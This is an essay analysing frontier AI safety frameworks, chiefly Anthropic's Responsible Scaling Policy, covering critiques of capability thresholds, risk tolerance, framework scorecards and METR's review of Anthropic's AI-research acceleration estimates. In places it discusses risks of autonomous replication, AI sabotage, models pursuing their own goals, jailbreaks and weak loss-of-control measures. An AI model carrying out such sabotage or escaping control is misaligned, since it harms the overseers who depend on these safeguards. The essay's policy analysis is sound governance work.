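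Some of this is out of date. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved its notes on safety levels to an appendix, so the missing upper levels matter less than they did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. But the thresholds still lack a sound basis. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their capability thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, and the thresholds differ even in the kinds of risk they address. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says developers mostly use capability thresholds to express how much risk they will accept, although these thresholds often leave out external factors such as who the attackers are. The same model is more dangerous when there are more skilled terrorists, but its position relative to the threshold does not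 change.

### Starting from the model or from the harm

The Katrina essay attributes the problem to the if-then form. It distinguishes a hazard, which is something that could do harm, from the harm itself. According to the essay, if-then reasoning starts by assuming that some capability of a model is a hazard and then works out how it could hurt people, whereas good governance should start from the harm and look at everything that contributes to it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report from the system safety tradition, similarly argues that safety is "misunderstood as model reliability".

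Google DeepMind starts from a harm and reasons backwards, but it considers only the ways a model could contribute to that harm. Someone with no particular interest in AI who reasoned backwards from an outbreak would also look at the companies that make DNA to order, laboratory security and how quickly hospitals notice an unusual disease. They might conclude that checking DNA orders would save more lives than filtering a chatbot. Applying a safety framework cannot lead to that conclusion, because a framework only sets out what the AI developer must do.

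The essay's main AI example is people who came to harm while using chatbots. Developers had built guardrails against particular kinds of content, but the models' safety training became less effective in the very long conversations some users had. The essay compares this with the car industry, where manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even if the contract prohibits it. The comparison fits everyday harms well, but the frameworks leave those to other policies. It applies to catastrophes only to the extent that developers make the same mistake there and guard only against the misuse they imagined.

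Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to that division of labour. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes since its first policy and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also observes that existing frameworks tend to cover only some kinds of risk. However, Khlaaf's complaint is about priorities, and even if she is right, it remains an open question whether Anthropic's framework handles catastrophic risks well.

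The essay's argument about governments is its most awkward part for defenders of the frameworks. In 2023 the American standards agency, NIST, published a broad guide to managing AI risk that covered how organisations work as well as how models behave. According to the essay, the agency and the British and American government institutes that test AI have since moved closer to the companies' methods. When the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, they relied mainly on the industry's standard benchmarks.

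Defenders count it as a success when governments take up company practices. The essay treats this as a failure, because officials then learn from a few rich companies what a responsible company does. Both descriptions fit California's law and the EU Code of Practice. Which is right depends on what the governments would have required if the companies had published nothing. Karnofsky thinks they would have required very little. Supporters of the essay's view can point to the American rules for federal agencies, which made officials assess each use of AI in its setting and which the Trump administration largely kept.

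They would like governments to extend that approach and to consult outside experts when deciding where to intervene. Assessing each use makes sense for a hospital or a benefits office, which can explain what it does with AI. Terrorists won't submit to an assessment, and the developer may be one of the few parties able to act early against them. The essay therefore makes a good case for the location claim, and a weaker case that developers should test their models less. It also supports the insider claim, but largely by analogy, since its evidence that companies lack the independence to regulate themselves comes from research on other fields, such as labour rights and the environment.

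### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend the insider claim most fully in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Their main subject is military AI, but they criticise Google DeepMind's framework by name. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and distinguished between estimating a risk and accepting it. An engineer can estimate how likely a reactor accident is and how many people it would kill. Whether that risk is acceptable in return for electricity depends on what the public values, and the public does not simply add up the injuries. Many people would think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with the estimate, and he regarded experts who also make the decision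 as a sign of autocracy.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now both set the risk threshold and make the case that their systems meet it. Traditionally, society first decides how much risk it will bear, and the risk threshold follows from that decision. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind partly reversed this order in its 2024 framework, where it planned to use a safety case to set the target for its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West also want the targets to state the tolerable risk in numbers, and complain that developers promise to avoid a "catastrophe" without defining it. That is a little unfair to Anthropic and OpenAI, which did give rough definitions, but neither company asked the public to approve them.

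This argument can stand without the weaker parts of the paper. Khlaaf and Myers West call the catastrophic risks of AI speculative, a judgement that has become harder to defend since April 2025. If the risks are real, it matters more who decides about them. Their history also presents nuclear power too favourably. Until the mid-1970s a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted the industry and regulated it, and Congress broke it up after years of criticism. But Congress could do so because the agency was a public body, and voters have no comparable control over the people who approve a Risk Report.

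The paper also accuses AI developers of using an arms race with China to justify lower standards. The frameworks mostly work against this, except for the escape clause, and the developer itself judges when that clause applies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks criterion by criterion. One developer received zero for how it defined its risk tolerance because the paper found no evidence that the company had consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators.

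For *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "accountability". They collected 25 results for each company, finishing in July 2025. Of the 75 documents, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion or perspective pieces, and the rest were guidance and research. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the language of texts creates and maintains authority. Two of them developed labels by coding samples independently, and one then applied the labels to all the documents.

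They found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. The companies presented their committees, and in Anthropic's case its safety levels and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, as reasons to trust them. They welcomed regulation as long as it was, in Anthropic's word, "surgical". Google conceded that leaving some transformative uses of AI to companies alone would be "undemocratic", but recommended self-regulation or shared regulation in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft, but governments also license reactors and certify aircraft.

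De and her colleagues describe their work as formative and exploratory, and it cannot establish who has power. Their method would classify a committee as a claim to authority whether or not the committee could veto anything. The study does support the insider claim as an account of what the companies want outsiders to accept. How much outsiders have to accept depends on the law, and California's law came after the documents were collected.

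In *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Pi objects to AI summits where selected experts talk in private, and to managing the risks of human-level AI without asking whether anyone should build it. Pi contrasts such summits with the 2025 French summit, whose organisers gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens, although these mostly reflected European and American views. Pi does not discuss the frameworks, but the argument applies easily to them, because the "trusted actors" whom companies promised in Seoul to consult need not include the public.

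Müller and Spielkamp's version is harder to extend to the frameworks. They argue that a focus on extinction substitutes technical solutions for the harder work of democratic legitimation, and that it suits companies because it does not threaten their business. But a pause commitment does threaten a company's business, at least if the company keeps it. A 2026 article in Just Security, written after Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment, calls for an independent layer of accountability between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. Such a body would answer the insider claim only if it could overrule a developer, and it is unclear where it would get that power without the state.

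### Safe models in an unsafe world

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its operators want. Casper (2025), in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if no catastrophe could come from the combined effects of many systems and everyone in control of powerful AI were benevolent and responsible. He expects AI to spread as earlier technologies did, leaving some of it controlled by people who are neither. Nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, yet the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. Casper therefore doubts that there will be a moment after which AI is safe. He wants the field to concentrate on building governments' capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

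The frameworks deal more with misuse and theft than with alignment, so they already assume that some people are malicious. An example Casper gave in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira connects them to his argument. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator, with filtered training data, filters on user requests, and bans for people who broke the rules. Casper says he has never found evidence that any online community consistently used it to make fake pornography of real people. That August another company's generator, Stable Diffusion, was released for anyone to download. Its training data included a lot of pornography, and such fakes are now very easy to make. A framework that assessed DALL-E 2 alone would have recorded a success, even though the people in the fake pictures would have been no safer. The example is good evidence for the location claim, though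 the harm is much smaller than the ones the frameworks cover.

Casper makes another argument, which would be more damaging to the frameworks if true. He thinks companies that can make each powerful system less risky may build and release more of them, so that the total risk rises. This resembles the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines burned less coal per mile, but people used them so much more that total coal consumption rose. The frameworks' forcing function could therefore add to the total risk, because finishing the safeguards also allows the launch to go ahead. Casper calls the effect very plausible but offers no measurements. It would be hard to measure, since competition might have led the companies to release the same models anyway.

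A researcher who works mainly on technical alignment replied that hardly anyone in the field believes alignment is enough, and that practically every alignment researcher also talks about governance and competition between companies. Organisations act on this belief too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest in the field, had moved from alignment to governance, and Paul Christiano's research centre had given rise to METR. Casper answered that he was judging large parts of the field by what they did, whatever they said. The researcher objected that the field was bound to look technical if Casper counted only people doing technical work.

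The researcher has the better argument about what people believe, but that part of the reply does not answer the charge about the frameworks, which concerns what they require companies to do. People who care a great deal about politics can still write a policy that tests only models. Karnofsky hoped for regulation from the start, yet the if-then commitments he promoted are about the capabilities of models. METR is also an odd choice as an example of non-technical work, because much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether its work is technical or institutional.

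The researcher also made a point that does apply to the frameworks. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses under weak precautions even though much stricter ones exist. That is a reason to require the stricter precautions, and it doesn't mean that developing them was a waste of time. The same is true of safeguards for AI. DALL-E 2 did not stop the fakes, but it showed that a company could offer a powerful image generator and prevent this kind of abuse, which would help a government require the same of other companies.

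Casper agreed that such protections are good to have but objected to how much of the companies' effort went into alignment. By 2026 he wanted to halt research on aligning AI that is smarter than people. Another commenter questioned whether the challenge is never-ending, because AI much more capable than humans would transform institutions as well. If so, the frameworks need to work for a few decades at most. Either way, the value of guarding one company's model depends on how soon someone else releases a comparable model without safeguards. For image generators it took four months, far less time than legislators usually need to pass a law.

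## The case that the frameworks are too weak as risk management

A third group of critics thinks the frameworks are not technical enough. Nuclear regulators and other mature safety bodies have engineers estimate how likely an accident is and compare the estimate with a limit. These critics object that the frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities and promise safeguards, without giving an estimate or a limit. They want more expert method, which puts them partly at odds with people who think experts already have too large a role. The two groups overlap, since Khlaaf and Myers West also want developers to state the tolerable risk in numbers. If the third group is right, calling the frameworks "technocratic" gives them too much credit, because companies are using their own discretion where they should be using an expert method.

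### The objection of 2023

Soon after Anthropic published its first policy, a critic who had worked on AI standards in European and international bodies compared such policies with ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first sets its risk tolerance, which defines how much risk it will accept in both likelihood and severity. It then searches systematically for what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each possibility, and changes the project until the risks fall within the tolerance. Afterwards it continues to monitor the risks and reports to the people exposed to them. The aim is to show that the risk is low enough, so an organisation that does not know how large the risk is has failed, even if it admits this.

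The critic found three main faults. The policies stated no risk tolerance and assigned no likelihoods. They had no procedure for finding risks that nobody had thought of yet. And every developer thinks it is safer than its rivals, yet METR's escape clause would let a company race ahead on that basis.

Anthropic's policy shows why the first fault matters. It said that an ASL-3 model would be "unlikely" to be able to persist by itself in the real world. The critic asked whether that meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand, and doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand. Without a number, nobody could say after an accident whether the company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. METR's example of a biological threshold had a similar gap. It described a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as capable of developing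 a weapon as a specialist with a doctorate, but METR did not explain why "most" was the right share, or whether a model that did this for a tenth of them would be acceptable.

The critic wanted to keep the tests but use them to monitor risks that had already been estimated. An independently chosen panel of risk experts, AI specialists and forecasters would estimate how likely a state such as Russia or China was to steal an ASL-3 model within a year, how likely the stolen model was to leak, and how likely someone was then to build a weapon with it. When the critic asked some forecasters and safety researchers a cruder question, several put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 model causing human extinction at more than 1%. These were guesses from acquaintances, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk. But few people would call a policy responsible if it openly accepted a 1% chance of extinction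 every year, and readers could not tell from the policies whether they accepted that much risk.

A defender replied that nobody thought the policies were sufficient, and that what mattered was whether they made better regulation easier to pass. This reply, which is close to Karnofsky's argument, answers the charge that the policies were useless. It is a weaker answer to the critic's other worry, that legislators could not tell a strong policy from a weak one when the difference lay in details nobody had quantified. California's law leaves the thresholds to the companies, which suggests that the worry was reasonable.

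### Risks that nobody has identified

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the review in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. The three reviewers think that building superintelligent AI with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but they argue that even someone with much milder worries should find the frameworks inadequate.

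Their main complaint is that developers guard against the dangers they have identified and treat the rest as negligible. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. The frameworks make some attempt to avoid the mines that developers can detect, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also research how to detect more of them. Hardly anything in the frameworks deals with the mines nobody can detect yet. Oil companies, by contrast, assume that they have missed some risks. They record the risks they know about, and they investigate accidents and near misses to try to identify ones they didn't.

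Anthropic recognised in its March 2025 policy that highly persuasive AI could be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. The company also promised in that policy to make a compelling case that no threat it left out posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a developer could reasonably leave out persuasion if it had shown the risk to be below some percentage, but not because the risk is poorly understood. They also point out that even if each omitted threat is small, the total may not be.

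The reviewers find similar overconfidence in how developers describe tests. A framework typically says what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold, but the developer can act only when it *believes* this has happened. A test may miss a dangerous ability, and the reviewers found no framework that properly allowed for this. They are sometimes pedantic, since a policy cannot repeat "we believe" in every sentence, and their review of OpenAI concerned a version from 2023 that the company replaced the same month. But it is reasonable to ask a developer to estimate how often its tests miss something, and to say how many misses it would tolerate in exchange for fewer false alarms.

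### A reactor limit beside a capability threshold

The American nuclear regulator expects a reactor design's calculated chance of core damage to be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Core damage means that the fuel overheats and starts to fail. American power companies ask for 1 in 100,000, and the best plants in operation achieve about 1 in a million.

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic defines its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons in words. The threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, such weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It only determines when stronger safeguards are due, so it is fairer to compare the reactor limit with what those safeguards should achieve. For the safeguards, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals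 and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

To turn these phrases into something like the reactor limit, one would need at least the following numbers:

- how many people with that background try to make such a weapon in a year;
- how often they would succeed without the model, and how often with it;
- how many deaths count as catastrophic;
- how likely the developer's tests are to miss the ability;
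- how often an attacker gets past the safeguards or steals the model;
- the highest yearly chance of a catastrophe that is acceptable.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people try to cause a catastrophe each year, that unrestricted use of the model raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point, and that one in 20 gets past the safeguards. The model then adds 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 catastrophes a year, or one a century, which is a hundred times the reactor limit. To meet that limit, the safeguards would have to stop all but one attacker in 2,000.

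Those inputs are invented, and an engineered pandemic would be far worse than most reactor accidents, so the limit should probably be stricter. Still, the calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower has to say whether they expect fewer attackers, less help from the model or better filters. When the standard is only "significantly", people can agree on the wording while disagreeing about all three.

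Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere. It will consider its AI research threshold met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress. Under another threshold, a weapon counts as catastrophic if its consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. These thresholds describe what models can do and how bad the results could be, but not how likely those results are.

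### How the frameworks score

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to judge these frameworks when only four existed. Their seven criteria include whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion, using 21 more specific questions as a guide. Alaga and colleagues graded no real frameworks, and the poor marks in their paper are for imaginary ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, nevertheless cites the paper as an example of experts giving existing frameworks low grades.

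A study last revised in 2026 scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and divided them into four areas of equal weight. A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and gets 0% if it does not mention the criterion. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

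| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
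| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Best of all twelve combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The companies scored highest on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. Their weakest areas were those the critics of 2023 and 2025 would have predicted. No company promised to search for entirely new kinds of risk, and none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. None set a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as the share of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals) allowed to succeed. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%.

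The researchers scored only what companies wrote, and they chose a deliberately ambitious standard, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic is a third of the way to being safe. Amazon came first for protecting model weights partly because it filled nearly three pages with technical detail. The group behind the study had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. A broader scorecard of companies' safety practices gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study also assessed Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since rewritten. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found some of the same gaps in the leading developers' updated frameworks, which sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clarity about who decides.

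The scores also show that a framework can define harm precisely and still do poorly on reducing risk. xAI was unusually precise about the harm it wants to prevent, defining it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. It scored as well as Anthropic on analysing risks but came last on reducing them.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance (bottom row of the table), against a median of 20%. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by imitating their peers, for instance by appointing a risk officer or a board committee. The same company would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet or because no developer has been willing to use them.

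A quarter of the marks depend on governance, which includes internal auditors and whether staff can raise concerns safely. Established risk management therefore covers organisations as well as machines, and here its advocates agree with the system safety tradition. They differ from the sociotechnical critics mainly in their remedies. Pistillo, for example, wants standards bodies to list the simpler skills a model must have before it can do something catastrophic, so that all developers can test for them. That would make the frameworks easier to compare and check, but developers would still be looking for danger in the model.

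### The LeCun test

Vague wording in a safety policy does the least harm when the people applying it share the concerns behind it. In 2024 Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, proposed the LeCun test, a thought experiment about the opposite case, named after Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who is sceptical of such concerns. In the test, another developer adopts Anthropic's policy as binding but puts someone in charge who thinks the concerns about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer will still behave safely, or at least fail visibly and have to answer for it. Bowman compares this with the cybersecurity standard SOC 2, which gives a company some real protection even if its managers never expect an attack.

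Anthropic's weapons threshold would probably fail the test. The sceptic could find that a model explains laboratory techniques well but decide that this is not significant help, because a diligent student could learn the same techniques from books. He could then write what he considered a strong argument for the model's safety. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, writing that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. In late 2024 one observer of the frameworks wrote that nobody knew how to write a policy that passed the test without being extremely conservative.

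A numerical risk tolerance would not be enough either. If a developer who doubted the danger were told to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, they would estimate it at 1 in a billion and carry on. Nuclear operators can do this less easily because a regulator can challenge their calculations. A limit based on a fixed test score is harder to evade, but the score may have little to do with the risk.

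The scoring study's criteria suggest a way to combine the two. A developer would derive from its risk tolerance both the test result that triggers stronger safeguards and the measured performance those safeguards must reach. The sceptic would then have to meet targets that outsiders could check, and other experts could challenge the reasoning behind them. But the targets would be only as good as that reasoning, and Bowman warns that making commitments too detailed too early can tie a company to costly busywork.

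### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

Developers reply that the science is not ready. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will be needed. Meta hopes that publishing its framework will encourage research on quantifying risks. Cohere left out the danger of AI acting autonomously, partly because studies of its likelihood lacked mature methods.

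The risk from an AI model is harder to estimate than the risk of a nuclear meltdown. Engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown without waiting for one because they know how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Attackers also adapt to the safeguards, and a test may not reveal everything a model can do, so two careful teams could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

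Collman and colleagues answer that even a rough guess is informative, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. They argue that developers who understand a risk poorly should publish a wide range. The 2023 critic adds that nuclear experts in the 1970s also faced rare, poorly understood accidents and learned to estimate their likelihood by trying.

The developers' reply also addresses less of the criticism than it appears to. Stating a risk tolerance requires no science, because Starr distinguishes accepting a risk from estimating it. A company could announce the yearly chance of catastrophe at which it would stop, even if it did not yet know how to measure that chance. Developers can already measure some of the inputs to such an estimate, including how often their testers get past the filters and how often better prompting later reveals an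 ability that the first tests missed.

A company that releases a model has already made a judgement about the total risk. In May 2025 Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", and since 2026 it has weighed the risks of its models against their benefits. Both require some idea of how large the risks are. If Anthropic cannot say whether the total risk is closer to 2% or 0.02%, it has little basis for its judgement.

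A company could publish a conveniently low number that looks more scientific than it is. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing numbers because honest ones would alarm investors and legislators. If a company showed how it reached its number, outsiders could challenge a flattering number more easily than a flattering adjective. The uncertainty is a good reason not to let a single probability automatically decide whether a model is released, but a poor reason to withhold both a tolerance and a range.

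## Whether measured thresholds decide what companies do

Of the thresholds in the frameworks, the one for autonomous replication in Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to letting a test score decide what the developer did, but Anthropic still used judgement in applying the policy. A model met the threshold if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had swapped the listed tasks for others it considered better evidence, without first amending the policy. The policy also called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin to keep a model from growing past a threshold between rounds of tests. In one domain Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. It had no technique that could predict the margin with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions and on what it had observed so far.

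Such choices mattered little in 2024, when the models were still fairly weak, but they mattered more from 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its models were below the thresholds.

### Biological weapons

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without establishing that any model had crossed the biological threshold. It explained the following February that it put the safeguards in place as a precaution when its models had clearly approached a threshold but it could not tell whether they had passed it.

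Quick tests are better at showing that a model's risk is low than that it is high. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is unlikely to make a novice much more dangerous, so a low score is good evidence of low risk. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make that argument. A high score is much weaker evidence of high risk, because someone with a knowledgeable assistant may still fail at the laboratory work. Anthropic called the range between clearly low and clearly high risk a "zone of ambiguity".

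Anthropic tried to resolve this ambiguity by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial. Such a trial is closer to what the threshold describes than any set of questions, because it can show what people can do in a laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, which Anthropic attributed largely to the studies taking so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

Slow trials therefore have the opposite weakness to quick tests. A trial that finds danger stays useful after the model is out of date, because if last year's model gave people a lot of help in the laboratory, this year's probably does too. But a trial that finds no danger provides little evidence about the model now on sale. Even with excellent tests of both kinds, Anthropic might not have known whether its newest model had crossed the threshold.

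The decision depended on where Anthropic placed the burden of proof. It could not show that the model was below the threshold, so it treated the model as if it had crossed it. No score required this, and a company that wanted proof of danger before acting could have waited, given the same results. It probably helped that Anthropic found it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, so the episode is poor evidence of what a developer would do in the same doubt if the safeguards threatened its business.

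Activating the safeguards also did not ensure that they ran everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 until April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger may have been slight. Still, the gap lasted for almost all of the first year after Anthropic officially decided that its models needed the filters.

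### How the AI research threshold changed

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to test than the biological one, because the test has to measure the company's own progress. Anthropic has also reworded this threshold several times.

| Version of the policy | In force from | What the threshold describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate levels: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically accelerates "effective scaling" |
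| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in AI capabilities overall, and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of progress that Anthropic observes or expects and that AI plausibly helped to cause |

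Under version 2.1, a model reached the lower of the two levels once it could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case", which identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this level. The company added that confidently ruling out the level was becoming steadily more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

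Anthropic handled this doubt differently from the doubt about biology. It maintained that the threshold had not been crossed, but it kept a promise made at the launch of its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. Such a report covers much of what the affirmative case would have covered, so Anthropic did a good part of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. This may have been a sensible compromise, but the policy did not provide for it.

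Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced the idea of two years of progress in one. Readers soon pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which AI systems improve or that it doubles what each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the first meaning and wrote that the change did not significantly affect the policy's substance.

The two readings differ greatly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. AI models improve because developers use more computing power in training and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Cotra puts the required factor at roughly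 two to three, to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and AI assistance does not give them more of it. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, and the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Allowing for several months of this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times for each researcher, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

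Under the reading that Anthropic ruled out in April, doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough to reach the threshold. The sentence that ruled it out, which the company described as a clarification, put the threshold somewhere nearer a tenfold increase. Nothing suggests that Anthropic originally meant the lower figure and changed its mind, but anyone who wanted to hold it to the policy in March could not have told from the text which figure it meant.

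Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits the estimate well. These reports are weak confirmation, though, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

### What METR found

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In addition, Anthropic did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

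METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field.

By the next report, in August, it was unclear whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report, which METR also read, was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible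 that the true factor was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although the catastrophic risk from them was low. But most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. The two organisations disagreed mildly about how to describe a number very close to the threshold.

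METR published the review on 5 November together with a much larger study of its own, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR compared the rate at which scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

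It found that they were rising 1.9 times as fast. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate, at least on tasks with clear instructions and clear answers, but would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) summarised this in one sentence as development "around twice as quickly" as a year before, and left out the range.

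METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic kept more than half of the most informative evidence out of the public version.

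The result also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to defend. An outsider without access to those models could not have settled the question.

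### What two years of progress in one demands

To meet the threshold by the second route, Anthropic's models must improve as much in twelve months as they would have in twenty-four at the earlier pace. Multiplying each estimate by twelve shows how close the models come.

| Estimate | Factor | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 2 | 24 |
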